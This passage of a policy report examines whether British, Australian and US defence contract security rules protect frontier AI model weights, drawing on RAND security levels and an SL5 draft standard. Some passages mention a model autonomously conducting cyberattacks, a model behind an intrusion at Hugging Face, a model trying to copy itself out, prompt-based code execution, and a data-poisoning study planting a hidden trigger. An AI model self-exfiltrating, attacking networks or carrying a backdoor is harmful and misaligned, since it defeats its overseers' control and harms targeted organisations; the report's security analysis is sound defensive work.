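A bidder assesses itself with a questionnaire, which an online service scores immediately. The blank forms in the Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s *Cyber Security Model Question Sets* run from 7 pages for Level 0 to more than 70 for Levels 2 and 3. A bidder that falls short can still win if MOD accepts its cyber improvement plan, which becomes part of the contract. This lets MOD hire a promising company before its security meets the requirements. But the company can use the plan to explain why it can't comply instead of giving a date by which it will, so a company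 with a Level 3 contract may not have Level 3 security.

*DEFCON 658* (2022), one of the Ministry of Defence's (MOD's) standard contract conditions, makes all this binding. A supplier must meet the standard, repeat the questionnaire every year and tell MOD immediately if it believes a cyber incident may have happened. MOD can audit the supplier after an incident, and otherwise once a year while the supplier holds MOD information. The two sides try to agree on the scope of an audit, but MOD has the final say. Its auditors may not use the supplier's systems unsupervised.

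The main contractor must pass equivalent terms on to its subcontractors. It assesses the risk of each subcontract, so a firm that makes one drone component may get a different level from the firm that builds the drone. A defence company that built a chatbot on a frontier developer's model would assess the developer in the same way.

The 2022 edition has two weaknesses in how it covers subcontractors. It counts a company as a subcontractor only to the extent that it handles "MOD Identifiable Information", meaning electronic information that could identify a defence capability, activity or person. A developer that delivered a model file and never saw a prompt might therefore not count. The main contractor may also rely on what a subcontractor tells it, where that is reasonable, and is not in breach if that information is wrong. MOD has since updated the condition, so newer contracts may differ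 on both points.

### Raising the requirements on a signed contract

The 2022 edition gives MOD "absolute discretion" to change the standard, the contract's risk profile, or both, and defines the standard "as amended or replaced from time to time". If MOD raises a contract from Level 1 to Level 3, the supplier has eight weeks to submit a proposal for a higher price or more time. MOD decides on the proposal, and the supplier can take the decision to dispute resolution. MOD doesn't have to withdraw the new requirement in the meantime, even if it rejects the proposal.

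The power resembles an American change order, but MOD has more control over the cost. It pays only costs that are reasonable, attributable to the contract and not already recovered elsewhere. If a developer spent $30 million isolating a training cluster that serves all its customers, MOD could argue that it owed only a small share. A developer that understood this would try to cap its costs before signing, or turn down the contract if its British defence revenue was small.

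MOD can also issue security instructions for a single contract, which the supplier must follow as soon as reasonably practicable. The clause on price adjustments mentions changes to the standard and the risk profile but not these instructions, so on a literal reading the supplier might get no extra money for following them. The instructions are probably the quickest tool for a government that learns of a new threat to model weights halfway through a contract. But the 2022 condition exists to protect MOD's information, and a developer could object that guarding its own weights has nothing to do with that.

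The Ministry of Defence (MOD) has used its general powers slowly. It published the fourth issue of the standard in May 2024, for information only, and put it into effect on 3 December 2025. MOD's *Implementation of CSM (v4) and revocation of Interim measures* (2025) moves existing contracts to the new version at their yearly review. Before each contract's anniversary, MOD tells the supplier the contract's new risk profile, and the supplier then completes the new questionnaire. MOD has to assess each contract again because the old profiles, from Very Low to High, don't correspond to the new levels. Main contractors can't pass new levels down to their subcontractors until they have received their own.

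A contract whose anniversary fell on 2 December, just before the start date, had its first yearly review under the new version in December 2026, about two and a half years after the Ministry of Defence (MOD) published the standard. The arrangements were still current that month, according to MOD's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a running list of notices to suppliers.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had a contractual right to fresh evidence from suppliers every year, but for the four and a half years before December 2025 it did not routinely ask for it. MOD paused yearly reviews in 2021 until it had a new online tool, leaving many suppliers without a review for years. *Interim Process in support of DEFCON 658* applied the pause to every contract containing DEFCON 658, even those with a High risk profile. From 4 June 2021, MOD also suspended the duty to pass the requirements to lower-tier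 subcontractors, except where the risk was High.

### Does the British standard cover weights?

Earlier versions of the British scheme protected MOD Identifiable Information, so they had much the same gap as the American clauses. Issue 4 of the standard applies to a supplier's "business-critical operations" across the whole legal entity. The Ministry of Defence's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026), which MOD issued in March after suppliers asked for clarification, defines these as the activities, systems and assets that a company needs to keep operating, and whose loss or compromise would materially harm its ability to do so. The standard covers data that these operations need "irrespective of ownership".

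A frontier developer's weights and training cluster both seem to meet the test, because it can't serve any customer without the weights or produce the next model without the cluster.

The British text leaves room for argument, as it lets each supplier decide which of its operations are critical, provided it justifies the choice. A developer might say that stealing a copy of the weights doesn't disrupt its operations, because the original stays in place and the service keeps running. That argument is weaker for tampering, since an intruder who altered the training systems could damage every later model. MOD could avoid the dispute by naming the weights and the cluster in the contract.

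The certificate's limit to one legal entity may matter more. If an American developer sold to MOD through a British subsidiary, the weights might belong to the parent company and be stored in the United States. The subsidiary would depend on the parent's systems, and the standard requires suppliers to show that the outside services they rely on meet the controls. But a certificate for the subsidiary would not automatically cover the parent. Making the parent a party to the contract would protect MOD better.

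Even where the standard covers the weights, MOD may not learn that someone has stolen them, because the 2022 edition of DEFCON 658 defines an incident in terms of MOD's information and the systems that hold it. The edition also requires suppliers to protect MOD's information at least as well as their own proprietary information, such as model weights, but this does not require them to protect the weights as well as they protect MOD's information.

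Outside certification could help. MOD launched the Defence Cyber Certification scheme in May 2025 with IASME, which runs it. The Ministry of Defence's *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026) says MOD's buyers must accept a certificate at or above a contract's level as proof that the supplier meets the controls, although the supplier must still complete the questionnaire. The standard covers the whole organisation's critical operations, so a certifier, unlike an American CMMC assessor, would have a reason to ask about the training cluster.

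### The security aspects letter

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) gives suppliers a security aspects letter that specifies what is classified, much as the American DD 254 does. MOD's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) requires a letter when any part of the work is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or higher, unless the supplier will see the material only on MOD's premises. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE marks the more sensitive information within OFFICIAL, Britain's lowest classification. At SECRET and above, a further condition, DEFCON 659A, applies.

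The supplier must sign the letter before work begins. MOD reviews it at least once a year but can change it only by amending the contract, so raising a classification takes more paperwork than raising a cyber risk profile.

The letter can classify particular details of a product without classifying the whole product. In MOD's example, a radio transmitter is unclassified but its operating frequency is SECRET. Until the supplier assembles the set, it must protect only the parts that reveal the frequency. As with the DD 254, the letter for an AI contract could classify a model version trained on secret reports without covering the original weights.

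British defence suppliers must also ask MOD to grade defence-related projects that they fund themselves, including equipment "of defence importance" that uses no information from defence contracts. This rule could well apply to a company that trained a model to pick targets for drones. It fits a general-purpose chatbot much less well, because a chatbot is not obviously defence equipment and a high grade would make it impossible to sell to the public.

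### Memoranda and contracts with AI developers

Britain's best-known agreements with frontier developers are memoranda of understanding, not purchases. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed them with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. They cover subjects such as the use of AI in public services, investment in Britain, and research with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

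The memoranda are voluntary. English law enforces an agreement only if the parties intended to be legally bound, and the parties to these memoranda did not. If a developer stopped sharing information with the institute, the government could complain or cooperate less with the company, but it couldn't claim damages or order the company to resume. A memorandum's promise to work together on security therefore gives MOD none of the powers in DEFCON 658, though officials may learn how a developer protects its models and later write better contract terms.

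Government bodies also buy AI under binding contracts. In September 2025, Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract with the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) for cloud services that run disconnected from the public internet. MOD's standard conditions are public, but the risk profile and any special instructions for that contract are not widely known.

The public can read the templates for civilian purchases. In the Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 9C*, a security schedule for contracts under a government framework, the buyer marks the contract as higher-risk or standard. For a standard contract, the buyer can require Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed certificate, or Cyber Essentials Plus, the independently tested version, or no certificate. A blank template doesn't show which options a department chose when it bought AI. Departments must now generally publish contracts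 worth more than £5 million, but they can remove sensitive passages, which are likely to include security terms.

### Australia's membership scheme

Australia's Department of Defence vets companies through the Defence Industry Security Program. A company must join before it works with information classified PROTECTED or above, guards Defence sites, or stores and transports Defence weapons. Defence can require membership for other contracts.

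| Membership level | Highest classification |
|---|---|
| Entry | OFFICIAL: Sensitive |
| Level 1 | PROTECTED |
| Level 2 | SECRET |
| Level 3 | TOP SECRET |

A member can hold different levels for personnel, physical and cyber security. For example, a software firm whose engineers read secret files only at a Defence base may need Level 2 for its staff but only Entry level for its offices and network. A member's governance level must match the highest of the other three.

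Each member must keep a senior executive in charge of security and a security officer who handles the daily work, both Australian citizens able to hold a clearance. It must train its staff, run an insider threat programme and send Defence a security report every year. It must also report security incidents, suspicious approaches by foreigners and changes in its ownership. Defence can inspect a member and downgrade, suspend or end its membership. A company that loses a membership its contract requires may lose the contract.

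Because membership is separate from any one contract, Defence can raise the requirements for every member at once. For cyber security, it has been moving members from four of the Essential Eight to all eight, with a target of the second of three maturity levels. The Essential Eight are basic defences that Australia's signals intelligence agency recommends, such as prompt software updates and a second login factor. A member that dislikes a new rule can leave the programme, but must then give up its classified work.

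The programme offers little protection for an American developer's model weights. Members must be businesses registered in Australia, so the developer would probably join through a local subsidiary. The basic cyber requirements apply only to the corporate network that the member uses to deal with Defence, which does not include a training cluster in Texas.

### How the three countries compare

| | United States (DoD) | Britain (MOD) | Australia |
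|---|---|---|---|
| Does strictness follow the contract's risk? | Partly; it mostly follows the type of information | Yes, through a risk assessment of each contract | Partly; it mostly follows classification and the type of work |
| Can it rise during the contract? | Usually only if the developer agrees | Yes, by MOD's decision, with possible changes to price and time | Yes, through new membership rules |
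| Does it cover the developer's own weights? | Mostly no, until DoD completes its AI security framework | Probably, if they are critical to the company that signed | Generally no |

On paper, Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has the best system for adding protection late. A risk assessment can reflect who might attack a supplier, whereas a rule based on the type of information sets the same requirements whether the likely attacker is an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. A supplier with several contracts must also meet the highest security level any of them requires, so one sensitive contract can raise security across the company.

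But MOD's unilateral power applies only to companies that have accepted it. If a frontier developer refuses, MOD may have to settle for weaker terms or a weaker model. Australia, which has a smaller budget, faces the same problem.

Britain and Australia also depend on the security terms DoD can negotiate. When the three governments buy the same American model, their copies come from the same original weights. If DoD paid a developer to protect the cluster where it trains the model, Britain and Australia would benefit without paying anything.

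## What state-level attackers can do and what stopping them requires

The cost of protecting a training cluster depends on whom the developer has to keep out. Defences that stop a criminal gang may do little against an intelligence service that can recruit one of the developer's engineers. Most discussion uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND, a non-profit research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at frontier developers. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop the corresponding class.

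| Class | Size of one operation | Typical attackers | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
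| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

Classes 4 and 5 both include states. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 Class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of Class 5 operations. A developer therefore needs SL5 only if a major power ranks the developer's weights among its few most important targets. RAND says SL4 can "likely" stop Class 4 operations, but it is more cautious about SL5, saying only that one could plausibly claim it stops most Class 5 operations.

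### Ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine families. Four of the families are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth is specific to AI and includes prompts that trick a model into running an attacker's code. Most company security teams don't deal with the other four, which are picking up signals that leak from equipment, entering the building, tampering with a supplier's products, and bribing or blackmailing staff.

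Some of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. But the experts thought eight of the methods were probably feasible only for states, so a company could defeat every criminal group and still be vulnerable to all eight. Extra spending against one family of methods does not make up for a gap in another. For example, fixing software flaws doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an administrator.

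The feasibility ratings are expert judgements about an average technology company with SL1 defences, and frontier developers presumably have better defences. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and disagreed much more about spies and physical attacks. Counting known cases would not settle how feasible these attacks are, since advanced groups often stay hidden for years.

RAND's first report covered only the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to the techniques developers use to train better models. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen technique can be very valuable to a rival that has its own chips and engineers. A technique is also much easier to steal than a large file, because an employee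 can explain it in conversation. The experts at RAND's workshop worried most about human sources, including staff who talk carelessly. A contract condition that protected only the weights would not address this risk.

### What SL5 would demand

At SL3, a developer cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and makes the rest work through software that lets them use a model without copying it. SL4 adds limits built into hardware, since a state may know of flaws in any software. It also requires confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

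RAND's experts disagreed sharply about what it would take to stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a Class 5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others called that limit unnecessary or impractical.

The most detailed account of SL5 so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The draft adds to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls on which FedRAMP is based, and focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

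It would put training and development on a network not connected to the internet. Inside that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where machines run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Offices elsewhere could connect to the wider closed network through encrypted links, with two encryption devices from different suppliers in case one has a flaw.

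The enclaves would also have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them in 27 minutes over an ordinary data centre link of 10 gigabits per second, but would need 185 days over a link limited to one megabit per second, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. This defence works only because weights are so large; a five-megabyte engineering drawing would get through the slow link in 40 seconds.

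The limit is harder to apply to a model that serves the public. A service that sends a million tokens (pieces of words) a second needs about four megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief who could use the whole connection could steal the two terabytes in under six days. This may be one reason RAND's experts disagreed about such limits: some considered them very useful, while others considered them both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

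In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting. People at the highest level would be closely monitored and have their references interviewed, and nobody would enter the most sensitive areas alone. They call this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance but leave open whether it would be enough. The government may have to help because a company can't, for example, consult intelligence files on a job applicant.

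SL5 also requires chips that decrypt weights only inside themselves and block access from the host computer, even if an attacker controls that computer. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so an AI developer has to ask for them long before it needs them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also favours protecting weights in hardware and calls defending them against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

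The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material, with shielding against leaked radio signals. Outside data would stay in a separate area until software and people had checked it for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks from sophisticated attackers.

### How long it would take, and whose help it needs

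In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

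Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, argued in an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, that no existing facility could make full use of frontier models while defending them against a top-priority state operation. He proposed starting with small government pilot sites and then building full-scale data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories.

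RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic about facilities that only run finished models, saying that SL5 versions "can be implemented today using proven technologies". These facilities would use data diodes, which physically let data travel in only one direction. Operators would have to accept fixed software, few connections and tight restrictions on entry. The study recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so its claim still has to be tested by building a facility and seriously trying to break into it.

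These estimates are compatible because running a finished model is much simpler than training one. During training, researchers constantly change their code and move huge amounts of data between machines. According to the draft standard, its own rules might make training across several sites infeasible. DoD could put its own copy of a model in an SL5 facility fairly soon, but the developer would still have trained the model somewhere else.

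### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it plans for. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a security standard meant to protect its more dangerous models against criminal groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state.

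Anthropic reasoned that models at that level would not add much to the harm such states could already do. That may be right about biological weapons, but it doesn't address DoD's concern that a rival would gain the military tool DoD is paying for.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the older protections should continue, that security must now cover insider threats, and that the industry recommendation names RAND's SL4. He doubts that the policy will lead Anthropic to meet the recommendation by itself.

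Other developers have promised less. In August 2025, xAI claimed in its risk framework that its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor", a standard that does not cover states. In his essay, Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their policies since then.

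These are all claims by the companies or readings of their policies, and there is little outside evidence. A co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though developers were likely to move away from this. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but someone would have to attempt a break-in to find gaps in the security itself.

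It is therefore unclear whether any frontier developer has reached SL4, and the government may not know either. In August 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury Secretary how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

Data centres may also be weak. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says sites now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that those outside the West will be especially vulnerable. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft, looks for gaps in data centre security and offers basic recommendations.

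### State intrusions at contractors and cloud hosts

Security clauses have not kept states out of defence companies. In February 2022, the FBI, the NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) warned that Russian state hackers had been breaking into cleared defence contractors since at least January 2020. The hackers guessed passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited known software flaws. They stayed in some networks for six months or more, and in one case in 2021 they took hundreds of documents.

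All of these methods fall under RAND's categories of ordinary hacking. NIST SP 800-171 already required a second login factor and timely fixes for software flaws on systems holding controlled unclassified information. The agencies did not publish the contracts, but most likely some companies had not done what their clauses required, or the hackers got in through systems the clauses didn't cover.

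In October 2022, the same agencies described a longer intrusion. Several advanced groups had been inside one defence company's network, some from January 2021 to January 2022. The agencies did not name the groups' countries. The groups used a stolen administrator account, searched mailboxes, and split sensitive files into small pieces before removing them. CISA began responding in November 2021, when at least one group had been inside for ten months. The 72-hour reporting rule would not have applied until the company noticed the intrusion.

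In 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government got into Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the group had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a user has logged in. The group used the key to forge logins and read mail at 22 organisations for at least six weeks. It took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

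Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for its consumer accounts and should have retired it by 2021. A separate flaw made the key work on government accounts too. Microsoft's government services were authorised under FedRAMP, which includes requirements for managing keys, but this did not prevent the failure. The State Department spotted the intrusion using detailed logs that were then available only with a more expensive licence. A condition giving every agency those logs could have helped other victims notice the group sooner, though it would not have kept the group out.

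The attackers used a key from the consumer side of the business to reach government email. An attacker could similarly reach DoD through a developer's training cluster.

### Theft from AI developers

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose conviction Senator Banks cited in October, committed the best documented theft from an AI developer without hacking. For about a year from May 2022, he copied text from company files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. They were so small that a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him.

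In early 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach a year later and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI thought the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI.

RAND also counts one definite case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access, so in both cases the weak point was a copy held outside the company. It is unclear whether a state has ever stolen a frontier developer's weights. Many national security experts told RAND that most operations of this kind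 never become public.

A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on a better model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. By its count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

The contract rules for networks don't help against distillation, because the attacker is a paying customer of the public service. RAND's benchmarks include limits on how much one account can ask, but an attacker can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Developers have a better chance of seeing the pattern if they share information with each other. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a July bill that would let them do so without breaking antitrust law. A distilled model is usually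 weaker than the original, so a state that wanted the full model would still have a reason to try to steal the weights.

### How AI changes the attack

RAND classifies operations partly by how many skilled people they need, and AI can now do some of those people's work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude's results sometimes included login details that didn't work.

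The UK AI Security Institute has tested similar abilities independently. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Frontier developers should be better defended than that, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

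The test shows that a small group could soon attempt operations that used to take a large team. That would bring some Class 3 attackers closer to Class 4, at least in hacking ability. AI helps much less with a state's other advantages, such as recruited insiders, access to telephone networks and protection from prosecution. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, although Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster because they don't need anyone's approval.

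A developer's own models may also become an insider threat. Banks's August letter points out that OpenAI took several days to realise that its own model was behind the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. Many of the same defences would work against it, particularly the closed network and the limit on outgoing data.

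### Which attackers the contract rules would stop

RAND's benchmarks mention several of the standards that appear in government contracts, so we can place those standards roughly on the scale. The last column of the table is an inference from the benchmarks and the intrusion cases, and no test has confirmed it.

| Contract rule | Place in RAND's benchmarks | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|---|
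| CMMC Level 2 (NIST SP 800-171) | One item in SL3 | Opportunistic professionals and some criminal groups |
| CMMC Level 3 (paused) | One item in SL3 | Most criminal groups and some routine state operations |
| FedRAMP High | One item in SL4 | Most criminal groups and some routine state operations |
| IL6, for Secret data | Not listed | Many routine state operations |
| Rules for the most sensitive Top Secret data | One item in SL5 | Most routine state operations, but not reliably the top-priority ones |

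Meeting CMMC Level 2 is not enough to reach RAND's SL3. Level 2 requires NIST SP 800-171, which is only one of several dozen SL3 measures. The others include advanced attack exercises and software that makes model weights hard to copy, neither of which NIST SP 800-171 requires. CMMC Level 3 is meant to protect against state-backed attackers, but RAND places it at SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders, which is one step below the level for states.

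The rules for national security systems come closer to the SL5 draft, which also includes closed networks, cleared staff and guarded rooms in some form. The draft adds model weight controls that existing government baselines lack, and Thiergart and colleagues have yet to publish a detailed comparison with IL6. Even the strictest government rules have failed at times, and RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. If DoD modelled the top tier of its Section 1513 framework on these rules, that tier would probably stop far more attackers than CMMC does, but DoD could not rely on it to stop a Class 5 operation.

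Because these rules mostly don't reach a training cluster that holds no government data, the developer decides for itself which attackers to stop there.

### Open-weight models

RAND's scale does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody needs to steal them. DoD's security conditions for the open models it gets from suppliers such as Nvidia should therefore address tampering.

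A digital signature would show DoD whether anyone had altered the file in transit, but not whether the model had a fault before publication. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger, and that this number hardly changed as the models got larger. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model they tested was far smaller than a frontier model, so the result may not carry over to more harmful behaviour in larger systems.

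The most helpful condition would require a record of where the training data came from and who could change the model before release. A developer that signs a contract with DoD can supply this record, but if a contractor downloads the model, DoD may have to rely on its own tests.

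## How long a new condition takes, compared with the threat

A developer would need years to build the strongest defences, and a government that wanted them would first have to require them. The process has four steps: officials write a rule, contracting officers put it into contracts, companies build the protection, and somebody checks that it works. The steps can overlap, because a company can start building from a draft rule if it accepts the risk of building the wrong thing. DoD's long effort to protect its documents on contractors' networks, which led to CMMC, shows how long each step can take.

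### The CMMC timeline

DoD issued its first DFARS safeguarding clause in November 2013. Under its 2025 schedule, CMMC would have reached every relevant contract in November 2028, fifteen years later.

| Date | Step | Why the next step took time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | DoD issues a clause to protect unclassified technical information | DoD widened the clause and adopted a new standard |
| 2016 | DoD requires the 110 controls of NIST SP 800-171 | Companies had until the end of 2017 to build them |
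| 2019 | DoD's inspector general finds gaps, and Congress orders a new framework | DoD had to design a way of checking companies |
| September 2020 | DoD publishes an interim CMMC rule | Companies objected to its complexity and cost, and the Biden administration put it on hold |
| November 2021 | DoD announces a simpler version | DoD had to write new rules |
| October 2024 | DoD completes the rule that sets up the programme | A second rule had to put CMMC into contracts |
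| November 2025 | Phase 1 begins, with self-assessments | DoD planned a three-year phase-in |
| July 2026 | DoD suspends Phase 2 | DoD was worried about costs, especially for small companies |
| November 2028 | Planned end of the phase-in | The suspension covers the later phases too |

Writing the rules took longest. Congress ordered the CMMC framework in December 2019, and Phase 1 began almost six years later. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that companies found the first design too complex and outside assessments too expensive. About three-quarters of the roughly 200,000 companies DoD relies on are small businesses. The simpler version cut the levels from five to three, and DoD estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. DoD then needed two rules, the second of which (Federal Register, 2025) added a blank to the contract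 clause for the contracting officer to enter the required CMMC level.

DoD planned to phase CMMC into contracts over another three years. It would start to require outside Level 2 assessments in new contracts in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. A year later, it would have made those assessments a condition of extending existing contracts and started to require Level 3. A slow start would have given companies time to find an assessor, but GAO found that DoD had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, and GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage.

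DoD suspended the CMMC schedule before anyone could find out whether there were enough assessors. It argued that compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work (MeriTalk, *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*). The review was supposed to take 60 days. DoD received more than 1,100 responses totalling over 10,000 pages, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had people rather than AI read them all (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The pause was still in force in mid-November. That month President Trump made Davies acting national cyber director, and it was unclear whether she would keep her DoD job (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*). DoD is now unlikely to finish the phase-in by November 2028.

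The companies were supposed to have the 110 security controls in place by the end of 2017, but DoD still relies mainly on their word that they do. According to Washington Technology, one company, Logzone, paid roughly $500,000 in June 2026 to settle allegations that it had reported a nearly perfect score, which a DoD audit found to be wildly inaccurate.

Most companies kept preparing during the pause. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, 78.2 percent of respondents said they were still working towards certification or already had an outside Level 2 certificate, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. But only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said their main contractors had paused the requirement, which may help explain the result. Companies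 may build a protection early if an important customer keeps asking for it.

DoD could probably move faster with frontier developers, because several causes of delay would not apply to them. CMMC has to work for a five-person company, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and all of them can afford security teams. DoD could inspect them itself without waiting for a market of assessors to develop. However, CMMC could build on an existing standard, NIST SP 800-171, while for the strictest protection of model weights DoD would have to start from a standard that is still in draft.

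### The "unbiased AI" order

The Trump administration has put a condition on AI into contracts much faster. In July 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. On 11 December the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. DoD issued standard wording for its contracts in October 2026, fifteen months after the order, according to MeriTalk.

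DoD's wording gives a company 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model's answers may break the principles. DoD treats the principles as material terms, so it can act against a company that doesn't correct a violation. DoD officials may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

DoD could work this quickly partly because it issued guidance to its own staff instead of going through formal rulemaking. The developers also had little to build. They may have to provide an acceptable use policy, documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers, and most already publish something like the first two. Compliance is also easy to check, because users can see a biased answer, whereas nobody at DoD would notice a theft of weights from a developer's cluster.

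DoD's wording came seven months after the March deadline. Contracting officers still have to put it into individual contracts, and DoD has set no department-wide date for that.

These two cases give a rough range for the AI security framework that Congress ordered in December 2025 without setting a deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) warned contractors that CMMC also began with a provision in a defence act and took years to complete. If the framework takes as long as CMMC did from act to first phase, its requirements will start to appear in contracts in November 2031. If it moves as fast as the "unbiased AI" order, they will start to appear in March 2027. DoD may be able to use the faster route, since Section 1513 does not require a change to the DFARS. But that would shorten only the first two parts of the delay, and developers would still have to build the protection.

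### Which protections can a developer add late?

No frontier developer has published how long it took to add each kind of protection, so the best estimates come from similar work elsewhere.

A developer can shorten its access lists, turn on more logs and start reporting incidents within weeks, because these changes mostly involve settings and instructions to staff. CMMC allows 180 days for closing gaps at Level 2, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, and that is an outer limit for such changes. But a developer can restrict access to its weights only if it knows where every copy is and which login systems lead to them. The department itself struggles with this. It manages logins in several separate systems, and Ryan McArthur, an official in the chief information officer's office, complained in December of having to rely on "three-month-old Excel sheets", according to MeriTalk's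 *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*.

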